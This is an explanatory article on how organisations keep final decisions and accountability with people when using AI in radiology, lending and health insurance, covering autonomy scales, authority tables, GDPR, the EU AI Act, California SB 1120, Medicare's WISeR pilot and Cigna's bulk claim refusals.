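# How high-stakes AI systems keep final decisions, exceptions and responsibility with people

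## What it means to leave a decision with a person

Human oversight of AI means having people watch, correct and, if necessary, stop an AI system whose mistakes could harm someone. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, lenders to assess borrowers, insurers to sort claims, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. These organisations often say that a person makes the final decision, and some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require human oversight where the risk is high. But that description can apply to both a doctor who reads every scan from scratch and a clerk who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day. Telling these apart requires following a case from start to finish and seeing what each person can change.

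### One brain scan, from the scanner to the report

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova et al., 2025) describes how 67 hospitals in Moscow handled patients who arrived with suspected bleeding inside the skull between April 2022 and December 2024. Their CT scans went automatically to a city-wide radiology system. Commercial AI services analysed the scans within six minutes and returned a marked-up copy with an estimated probability of bleeding. A radiologist then wrote the conclusion, and could consult the AI's output or ignore it. Every month, experts checked 80 randomly chosen scans for each service.

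People enter this process at three points. City officials and testers were involved first, because each service had to pass validation before hospitals could use it. The radiologist is involved while the case is still open. The experts check scans afterwards, too late to help the patient being checked but in time to help later ones.

The experts' sample held 3,409 scans, of which 1,101 showed bleeding. The AI services missed 45 of the bleeds and raised 293 false alarms. The radiologists missed 12 and raised 4, and they caught all 45 of the bleeds that the AI had missed. That is a strong argument for leaving the report to them. The 12 are more awkward, because the AI had detected every one. A correct warning was available to the radiologist, who either did not look at it or did not believe it. (The experts could see both the radiologists' conclusions and the AI's results when they judged the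 scans, which may have flattered both.)

Other hospitals give the software a smaller job. *Product Classification*, from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, describes triage software that flags urgent scans for earlier review and passes on nothing else from its analysis. Such software doesn't diagnose patients, but it can greatly speed up detection. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* reports that one deployment cut the median time to detect a brain haemorrhage from 512 minutes to 19. A radiologist will eventually read every scan, but a patient whose bleed the software misses may wait behind those it has flagged.

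### Authority, responsibility and the difference between them

In the Moscow hospitals, the radiologist has *final authority* over the report, which is the power to settle a case so that nothing takes effect against their decision. The AI is *decision support*, which means it informs a person who then acts. An *override* occurs when the radiologist rejects or replaces the AI's output. An *exception* is a case that the system's rules or competence do not cover. One example is a scan taken after brain surgery, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists among the images that haemorrhage software handles badly. *Escalation* means passing a case from the system to a person, or from one person to a more senior one.

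*Accountability* is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a bad outcome and bear its consequences. *Liability* is narrower, a legal obligation to pay compensation or face a penalty. For example, a radiologist may have to explain an error for which the hospital owes compensation.

These often belong to different people. People with type 1 diabetes who use an automated insulin pump have final authority over their own dosing, as Gaube and colleagues describe it, and can switch the automation off at any time. They have no professional duty to explain to anyone how they use it. Their doctors set the underlying treatment, and the manufacturer controls the software.

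In mortgage lending, the lender's power to override the software is weaker than the radiologist's. Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from US lenders, supplies them with software called Desktop Underwriter, which only makes recommendations. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021), the lender must approve or decline each application, must look into information that the software missed, and is solely responsible for complying with the law. Formally, then, the lender has both the authority and the accountability. But Fannie Mae decides which loans it will buy, and under its *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023), an application that the software marks "Refer with Caution" carries more risk than the company accepts for loans assessed in this way. A lender that disagrees can still lend its own money, but it cannot sell the loan on the basis of the software's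 assessment.

### In the loop and on the loop

The most common labels for human oversight describe a person's position relative to a "loop" of machine decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, used them to classify robots. A weapon with a human *in the loop* fires only on a human command. One with a human *on the loop* selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. Civilian usage is similar. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg uses "in the loop" when a person approves the output and "on the loop" when a person monitors the process and can intervene.

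In practice, if the person does nothing, a system with someone in the loop holds the case, while a system with someone on the loop goes ahead. The insulin pump is a fairly pure example of an on-the-loop system. It adjusts the background dose through the night while the person with final authority is asleep, and relies on an alarm to wake them.

Beyond that, the labels don't help much, partly because people use them loosely. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, add a third, "human in command", for people who hold ultimate authority. Their example is a researcher who reviews an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial and approves, changes or rejects them. That researcher does nearly the same thing as the one in their example of a human in the loop, who reviews an AI's choice of trial participants and confirms it.

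The larger problem is that a person can be in the right position and still have no real influence on the decision. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite a reading time of about eight and a half minutes for a normal brain scan and 13 to 14 minutes for one that shows bleeding. A hospital that gave its radiologists two minutes to approve each AI-written report on these scans would still have a human in the loop, but that person would not have time to read the scan properly. The law firm DLA Piper warns of this gap between a governance document that keeps a person "in the loop" and a workflow that leaves that person short of time and information. Under European data protection guidelines, quoted in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a decision still counts as automated if someone routinely applies the system's output "without any actual influence on the result". EDPS (2025),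 the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, adds that an organisation should not use the presence of a human to deflect accountability for what the system decides.

Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz offer a better test in their talk in the seminar report. They argue that oversight is effective only if the overseer has enough control over the system and its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, and intentions that fit the role. The hurried radiologist has the control but lacks the knowledge, while a call-centre worker may see that a refusal is wrong but have no way to reverse it.

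### What the designs borrow from older practice

Organisations divided decisions between two people long before AI. With a countersignature, one person prepares a document and another, usually more senior, signs it before it takes effect and so shares responsibility for it. Finance departments apply a stricter rule to large payments, requiring one employee to enter the payment and a different one to release it, so that one person's theft or typing error is not enough to move the money. In teaching hospitals, trainee doctors examine patients and propose treatment under a senior doctor, who lets them do more alone as they prove themselves and expects them to call when a case is beyond them.

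AI fits these arrangements imperfectly. The payment rule works because both employees have something to lose and the second can roughly keep pace with the first. An AI system can prepare a thousand cases while its checker reads one, and it loses nothing by being wrong. Trainees also have some sense of when a case is beyond their ability, whereas engineers have to build that into software as an explicit rule. Medical supervision also turns trainees into people who can supervise. If software takes over the cases on which trainees used to learn, the hospital will eventually have too few people able to check the software.

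### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, they watch the system and take over when it fails.

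Taking over is the harder of these jobs, and automation makes people worse at it. The operator steps in when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. But skill fades without use, and a once-experienced operator who has spent months monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators who ran a plant by hand would also come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, while someone just summoned by an alarm has to act with very little knowledge of the current situation.

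Watching an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to judge whether the computer is doing the job well. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear what the operator is supposed to check the computer's decision against. Ironically, the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest spending on training the people who stand by.

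The half-hour limit may not apply to hospitals and banks, because it concerns watching a quiet display, and reading one file after another is a different activity. The rest of the argument does not yet apply to the Moscow radiologists, who stay in practice by reading the scans themselves and were more accurate than the software they were checking. But if an organisation uses AI to spare its staff the routine cases, they lose that practice, and if a system becomes better than its reviewers, they again face the impossible task of checking it. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on work, or simulator training where that was impractical. For failures too fast for any human response, she wanted a reliable automatic one. If engineers could not provide it and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

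### Oversight in layers

Bainbridge wrote about a single operator at a control panel. Gaube and colleagues, who work in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, spread the work over a whole organisation. Their framework starts with a *task layer*, which consists of the job, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. An *oversight layer* surrounds it, made up of people assigned to reduce the risk from the task layer. They monitor the situation, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene. The framework then divides oversight by what the overseers examine and how quickly they can respond. For brain scans, the division is roughly as follows.

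| Kind of oversight | Who does it | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | Each AI output, against the images and the patient's history | Override or ignore the output, ask for a second opinion, escalate |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Patterns of errors and overrides over weeks or months | Restrict or suspend the AI, change protocols, require retraining |
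| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies | Audits, incident reports, use outside the approved purpose | Impose sanctions, restrict deployment, withdraw certification |

A radiologist who sees the same tool fail five times in one night can override it each time and report the failures, but the decision to suspend it belongs to someone else. If nobody reads the reports, the hospital has a capable radiologist whose knowledge of the failures doesn't reach anyone who could act on it.

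The table lists roles, and one person can fill several. The radiologist who uses the AI to read a scan is also the AI's real-time overseer. This is realistic about staffing, but it lacks what made the payment rule strong, a second person who did not do the first person's work.

Gaube and colleagues tried the framework by filling in a template for four settings: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that responsibility could be diffused between two designated overseers, because each could assume the other was watching. It is useful to find such a risk before a system goes live, but a paper exercise cannot show that organisations using the template harm fewer people. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm, making them scapegoats for choices that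 designers or managers made.

### Five questions for any design

1. Who decides? The answer can differ by direction, since an organisation may let software approve an application and still require a person to refuse one.
2. Which cases reach a person? In Moscow every scan did. Where people see only the cases that the software finds doubtful, its confident mistakes go past them.
3. Who can stop the system? Setting aside one output and switching the whole thing off are separate powers. In the hiring example, the manager can ignore an applicant's score, while the technicians and compliance officers can shut down the scoring.
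4. Who can contest the result? Most of the people described so far work for the organisation, supply it or regulate it. A refused borrower does none of these, and may not know that software was involved.
5. Who answers for the outcome? A name on a form is easy to supply. The harder thing to establish is whether that person had the time, the information and the power to make the outcome different.

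## Deciding which actions the system may take alone

A mortgage lender that leaves "the lending decision" to its staff has assigned only one step in a long process. Before that step, an employee or a program reads the applicant's payslips, chases a missing bank statement, orders a valuation of the house and estimates the risk that the borrower will stop paying. Afterwards, the lender sends a letter and transfers the money. The lender has to decide separately who controls each action, because software that is good at chasing bank statements may be bad at judging a self-employed applicant.

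### Dividing the work

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For a loan, the prediction might be a 6% chance of default, and the recommendation might be to refuse. The decision is the refusal itself, and execution is sending the letter and closing the file. The same software can do one of these things or all four, depending on what the lender connects it to. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore describe a system's authority as a set of rights to read data, draw inferences, use tools and take actions. A lender might forbid its software to release money but leave it logged in to the payments system, in which case only a written instruction prevents the software from making a payment.

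*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a paper on kidney care, sorts actions into those the system takes automatically, those a clinician must confirm and those the system must escalate. Watching laboratory results and spotting missing tests are automatic.

Kandikatla and Radeljić assign oversight by risk, with a person in the loop for high- and medium-risk uses and on the loop for low-risk ones. But a single rating doesn't suit a system that does tasks with different levels of risk. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* rates a tool's independence separately from the impact of what it does. A tool that summarises office paperwork and one that explains a trial to possible participants may be equally independent, but a mistake in the explanation could lead someone to join a trial they would have refused.

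Organisations also need to ask whether they could undo a mistake. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends placing human checks before irreversible or high-consequence actions, instead of adding a nominal review at the end. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, apply this idea to machines that physically move or treat patients. They ask whether staff could notice a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or make up for it, and limit the damage. In their view, a good record is necessary but not sufficient, so a machine that rarely fails should still not act alone if nobody could recover from the failure.

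Lenders are likely to overlook whether they would notice a wrong decision. A borrower whom the lender wrongly approved will eventually miss payments, but one whom it wrongly refused goes to another bank or carries on renting, and the lender never finds out. Wrong refusals are therefore harder to correct than they look, even though the lender only has to reopen the file.

### The A0 to A4 scale

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of authority for clinical software. The article appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026. Applied to warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust after regular clotting tests, the levels would work roughly like this:

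| Level | Name | What the software does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows recent test results and the dosing guideline | Works out the dose and prescribes it |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a lower dose | Decides, then writes the prescription |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fills in the new prescription, ready to send | Checks and authorises it |
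| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Changes the dose within limits set in advance | Handles cases outside the limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the dose over months and adapts as the patient changes | Supervises the service |

The line between A1 and A2 is the *action-enablement boundary*, where the software starts to prepare actions that a computer can carry out. At both levels, nothing reaches the patient without a doctor, but at A2 the doctor can agree with less effort. Writing a prescription makes a doctor think about the drug, the dose and the patient, whereas a finished one can be sent with a click, including any error in it. Liu and Liu therefore require an authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Selecting forty prescriptions and clicking "approve all" is explicit, but it is not specific to any of the forty patients, and it is unlikely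 to be informed.

The *delegation boundary* lies between A2 and A3. From A3 onward, the software acts without anyone authorising each case at the time. The doctor has approved a rule in advance and finds out later what the software did. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical one, and places it at its own Level 3.

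The most useful feature of Liu and Liu's scale is that it gives a level to each pairing of a task with an action, within the workflow where the software runs, rather than to the software as a whole. The brain-scan triage software, for example, leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist but reorders the list without anyone approving each change. The reordering is arguably at A3, and a hospital that recorded the software only as "advisory" would miss this.

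For each permission, the hospital writes an *automation scope of practice*, which records what the software may do and under which conditions. The phrase comes from the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do without a doctor. For warfarin at A3, an entry might allow the software to change the weekly dose by up to 10% for adults whose results have been stable for three months and who had a test in the past week. If the patient starts an antibiotic, which can alter the effect of warfarin, the case would go to a nurse. The entry would also name who can suspend the permission.

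The permission comes with an *autonomy safety case*, a written argument that links it to evidence from the place where the software will run and lists the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions fail, the hospital withholds the action, moves it down a level or suspends it. For example, if laboratory results start arriving two days late, the hospital should move the software's dosing rule back to A2 until they arrive on time, even if the rule itself is as good as before. Liu and Liu do not treat A4 as a goal, and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level permanently.

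Applying the scale to documented systems and invented scenarios shows how the classification works, but does not establish that any of the systems is safe at its level. It is also not known whether two hospitals would give the same software the same level. Another difficulty is that the level depends mainly on who can execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. The scale records how strongly the software influences the decision only as a description, which does not set the level, so a recommendation that doctors follow every time can stay at A1.

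### An authority table for a mortgage lender

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) offers cybersecurity teams a template with one row for each workflow. Each row records how much autonomy the AI has, who answers for it and when the permission expires. The table below adapts the template to an imaginary European lender that receives 200 loan applications a day. In the table, an underwriter is an employee who assesses loans.

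| Action | Who decides | Limit | Can the lender undo it? | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing document | System | Three requests per application | Yes | A caseworker phones the applicant |
| Order a valuation | System | €500 per property, approved valuers only | No, but the loss is small | A caseworker orders it |
| Approve a standard loan | System | €250,000 and 70% of the property's value per loan; €5 million a day in total | Only until it sends a binding offer | An underwriter decides |
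| Approve any other loan | Underwriter, using the system's analysis | €1 million; the credit committee decides above that | Only until it sends a binding offer | A senior underwriter decides |
| Refuse a loan | Underwriter | The system has no authority to refuse | Yes, but the applicant may have lost the house | The application stays open |
| Release the money | One employee enters the payment, another releases it | The amount in the signed contract | Rarely | The payment waits |

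A limit on the daily total matters more than the limit on each loan. Suppose half of the 200 daily applications qualify as standard loans, averaging €200,000. Without a daily limit, the system could approve €20 million a day, and a fault that inflated applicants' incomes could affect €100 million of lending in a five-day week. A limit of €5 million a day cuts that to €25 million.

But the limit also stops the system after 25 average loans, which leaves 75 for the underwriters. At 40 minutes each, those take 50 hours, enough to occupy about seven underwriters for a seven-hour day. If the lender employs three, applications pile up, and its managers will be under pressure to raise the limit. The fallback in the table works only if there are enough underwriters to carry it out, so the lender has to work out the staffing before it chooses the limit.

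The system may approve a loan but not refuse one, and some US laws impose the same limit on health insurers. Each row needs a named manager and an expiry date, as in Zeltser's template. A lender might have tested its approval rule while house prices were rising, and an expiry date forces someone to check whether the rule still works after prices fall.

The refusal row is the most likely to mislead. Its entry, "Underwriter", is correct if underwriters read the file and decide for themselves. But the entry would be the same if they confirmed whatever the software recommended, and European law treats these two situations very differently.

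### When the law treats a decision as automated

Article 22(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a mortgage clearly has such an effect. Exceptions apply, for instance where the decision is necessary for a contract, but the organisation must then offer safeguards, including a way to get a person to intervene. Because of the word "solely", an organisation can seemingly avoid these rules easily by adding an employee at the end of the process.

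In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company to argue that it makes no decision when it only supplies a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender an unfavourable score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, the agency explained its method in general terms and withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied a number and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The judges also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the lender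 did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker.

At the imaginary lender, therefore, putting an underwriter at the end of the process does little to ensure that the underwriter makes the decision. If underwriters refuse nearly everyone below a certain score, the decision was made when someone calculated the score.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The test is close to the European guidelines, which already disregard a reviewer who has no actual influence on the result. But the UK is less strict about solely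 automated decisions, and lets organisations make most significant decisions this way if they provide safeguards. Tighter restrictions apply where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The AI Act imposes duties on both the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises Article 14 as requiring that a high-risk system's design allow its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use.

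These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to credit scoring, hiring and the other uses in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. By then only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, so lenders cannot wait until 2027 to settle who decides.

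The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, which gives providers a reason to describe their systems as merely advisory. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would leave providers little room to avoid the high-risk class this way. Bauer reads them as holding that a human reviewer does not take a system out of that class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output. The draft's passage on human involvement is stricter, because it bases classification on what the system is for. A provider therefore cannot escape the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement, even if the reviewer has full power to overturn the output.

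The important distinction in the draft is between general information and an opinion on the case. Software that finds the relevant legal provisions for an official deciding on a benefit claim may count as preparatory, but not if it produces a "specific recommendation or evaluation of the case", because it then plays a decisive role. Systems that profile people can never qualify for the exemption, which rules out most credit scoring.

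An authority table divides a workflow into small actions so that each can have its own limit. A provider might use the same division to argue that every component is harmless, with one program extracting income, another comparing it with the loan and a third ordering the results. Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would assess these programs as one system if their joint output materially influences the decision. It would treat AI agents that work together the same way. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expects to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

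### The FDA's independent-review condition

US medical device law gives developers a stronger incentive to keep software advisory. Software that supports clinical decisions is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the developer intends it to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when treating a patient. Another excludes software that analyses medical images, so the brain-scan tools are still regulated as devices even if a radiologist carefully reviews their results.

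In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said developers should make independent review possible by describing in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to build and test it, and which patient information is missing. The agency also excluded software for time-critical decisions, partly because people in a hurry are more likely to accept a suggestion without considering anything else. A January 2026 revision kept the independent-review condition but was more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

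This condition is more practical than simply requiring a human in the loop, since a doctor cannot check a recommendation without knowing its basis. But it only requires the software to make that check possible, so software with an excellent explanation qualifies even if no doctor opens it.

### Advisory on paper, decisive in practice

Suppose the imaginary lender's software recommends 60 refusals a day, and one underwriter confirms them at two minutes each. The screen shows the reasons for each recommendation and has a working override button. The underwriter is trained and has formal authority to disagree. On the A0 to A4 scale this is A2, provided someone accepts two minutes as enough for an informed authorisation. The software's design might well satisfy Article 14, and the lender could show an inspector the training records and job description that Article 26 requires. Showing the reasons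 on the screen would also meet a condition like the FDA's. The GDPR and UK tests are more demanding, since they depend on whether the underwriter actually influences the result, and they are much harder to apply from outside.

How often an underwriter agrees with the software can be a misleading measure of how well they check its recommendations. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 recommended refusals are wrong. A perfect underwriter would agree with 950 of them, and one who read nothing would agree with all 1,000. If the lender improves the software until only ten are wrong, the perfect underwriter would agree with 990, making the two very hard to tell apart. Bauer makes a similar point about Article 14, arguing that a system's output doesn't show whether a person is capable of overseeing it. A regulator can confirm that someone had training, but that is little evidence that they would catch a mistake.

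The same ambiguity affects the SCHUFA judgment. Banks might follow a score in almost every case because nobody thinks about it, or because they have examined it carefully and found it reliable. The applicant seems to need an explanation either way, and even a reliable score can be wrong about one person. This answers the objection that the judgment penalises accurate scores, which lenders have the most reason to rely on, but it does not help much in deciding whether the underwriter is doing a real job.

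The lender can get better evidence by examining how underwriters work. It could give them a random sample of files with the recommendation hidden, and compare their decisions with those they make when they can see it. It could check whether they open the payslips before refusing an application. It should also look at how much harder it is to override a recommendation than to accept it. If agreeing takes one click while overriding requires a written justification and a manager's signature, a tired underwriter has good reason to agree, even if the job formally includes the authority to override.

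Some critics think no amount of this will be enough. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Green (2022), who argues that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate. Green would shift the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not clearly define what level of review remains meaningful as systems become more autonomous. Utah's draft law of November 2026 attempts a definition for clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft would not count review as meaningful if the clinician has too many outputs to review or too little time.

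If a lender finds that its underwriters simply follow the software, listing "underwriter" in the table as the decision-maker is inaccurate. The lender can either give underwriters the time and freedom to disagree, and test whether they use that freedom, or change the entry to "system" and accept the limits and legal duties that come with an automated refusal.

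## Letting software approve but reserving refusals for a person

The imaginary mortgage lender lets its software approve a standard loan but not refuse one. This is *asymmetric authority*, a rule that lets a system make one decision and reserves the opposite decision for a person. The system is usually also allowed to sort and flag cases. US lawmakers have applied the idea mainly to health insurance, because health insurers often decide whether to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it, and a refusal can leave the patient without it.

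If most requests are routine and deserve approval, software can clear them in seconds and leave clinicians more time for the rest. Reserving refusals for a person also limits the damage from a fault, because the software can then only approve too much. How much protection this gives depends on what the software is approving.

### Which mistake is worse

The amounts in this table are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

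| Decision | If the approval is wrong | If the refusal is wrong | What software might do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays for a scan | The insurer loses $1,000 | A doctor finds a tumour months late | Approve |
| Aid agency gives a family food | The agency loses a $100 package | The family goes hungry | Approve |
| Pharmacy supplies a drug that may interact with another | The patient could die | The patient waits while a pharmacist phones the doctor | Hold |
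| Company pays a new supplier | A fraudster keeps $200,000 | The supplier gets its money a day late | Hold |

Suppose a human check costs $50 and always catches a wrong approval. Checking the scans is worthwhile only if more than 5% of the software's approvals are wrong, because 5% of $1,000 is $50. For the supplier payments, the threshold is 0.025%, or one in 4,000. The software's error rate would therefore have to be 200 times lower for payments than for scans before the company could sensibly let it release payments unchecked.

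The rule therefore has to be reversed for the drug and the payment, so that software may stop them but only a person may approve them.

Health insurance only partly fits the first row. An unnecessary operation can injure a patient and waste money, and some providers bill for treatment that nobody needed. If people see only the cases that the software declines to approve, they never see its wrong approvals, so an insurer that uses this design also needs to check a random sample of all approvals.

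### From request to refusal under California's SB 1120

California wrote the rule into its insurance law with *California SB 1120* (2024). Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to cover back surgery. The request would go through these steps:

1. The insurer's software compares the request with the insurer's clinical criteria. It must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about a group of patients.
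2. If the request meets the criteria, the insurer approves it and tells the doctor within 24 hours.
3. If it doesn't, the software has to stop. It may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, so it cannot offer a cheaper operation either.
4. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, considers the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The insurer has five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious and imminent danger.
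5. If the professional refuses, the insurer tells the doctor within 24 hours and writes to the patient within two business days. It must give the clinical reasons and the criteria it used, and explain how to complain. The letter to the doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

An insurer cannot stop treatment that has already begun until the doctor knows about the decision and has agreed to a new care plan. State officials can inspect the software and fine a health plan each time it breaks the rules.

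It is less clear that software may approve a request by itself. The law bars software only from denying, delaying or modifying care, and it reserves only denials and modifications for clinicians. But it also lets only a licensed professional make "a determination of medical necessity", and an approval is arguably one of those. A cautious insurer might therefore have a clinician confirm approvals too, and lose much of the time the design was meant to save. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) calls the software "decision support tools", which fits the cautious reading but doesn't settle the question.

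The law also sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many a clinician may do in a day.

Other states have worded their rules differently. Nebraska's LB 77, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits using an algorithm as the sole basis for a refusal, which has the same weakness as "solely" in the GDPR. Texas's SB 815 is stricter. It forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make a refusal even in part, although they may use one for administration and fraud detection. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, instead regulates the doctor, requiring a medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent judgement. This comes closest to addressing the real problem, but it is the hardest of the three to verify.

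### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, traditionally required advance approval for very few treatments. In January 2026, CMS, the agency that runs it, started a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies use AI to help review the approval requests.

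Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company should normally answer within three days, or two if the case is urgent. Before the company refuses a request on medical grounds, one of its clinicians must review the request and confirm that it does not meet Medicare's existing rules. The doctor can resubmit as often as necessary and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise. A doctor can also treat the patient without submitting a request first, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

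So far this resembles SB 1120. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025), described the clinician's review as consistent with the state bans, but it also warned that the companies might act as "modern-day bounty hunters". Its concern was how CMS pays them. For each refusal that stands, a company receives:

average cost of the treatment × (1 − share of claims already refused in 2025) × 25% × quality multiplier

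The quality multiplier is 100% for a company with a good score for accuracy and timeliness, and 90% for one with the worst score. An approval earns nothing. If a treatment costs $2,000 and Medicare already refused 10% of claims for it, each refusal would earn $450 for a company with the best score and $405 for one with the worst. The company with the worst score could therefore make up the difference by issuing about 11% more refusals.

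CMS has other ways to discourage bad refusals. The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists audits, and CMS can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. A company also loses its fee if the doctor resubmits successfully or wins an appeal, and it bears the cost of every further review. These measures deter wrong refusals when a doctor persists, but if the doctor or patient gives up, the company keeps the money. The company therefore profits most from wrongly refusing the people least able to contest its decision.

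Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared health records from the six pilot states with records from elsewhere in the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other treatments studied. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

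Some of the fall may come from doctors who stopped sending requests. The clinician's review offers no protection in those cases, because the clinician can only review requests that doctors send.

Human review seems to have mattered where doctors asked for it. In Texas, the share of requests approved rose from 62% initially to 84% after human review, according to a *Washington Post* analysis that AASM, the US association for sleep medicine, cites second-hand. If the first figure reflects the software's work, people approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had held back, which is a good reason to have reviewers and to doubt the software's judgments.

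The reviewers still work for a company that earns money when they refuse. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). In July, the Senate narrowly voted against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot.

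### Signing refusals in bulk

An insurer can have a doctor sign every refusal without any doctor considering the claims. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to former employees quoted in Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023), the system, called PxDx, flagged claims for tests or treatments that were not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor, quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, said that signing 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

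Doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records that ProPublica reviewed with The Capitol Forum, another news organisation. That is about 100 hours of work in total. At five minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full-time for the two months. One doctor refused roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

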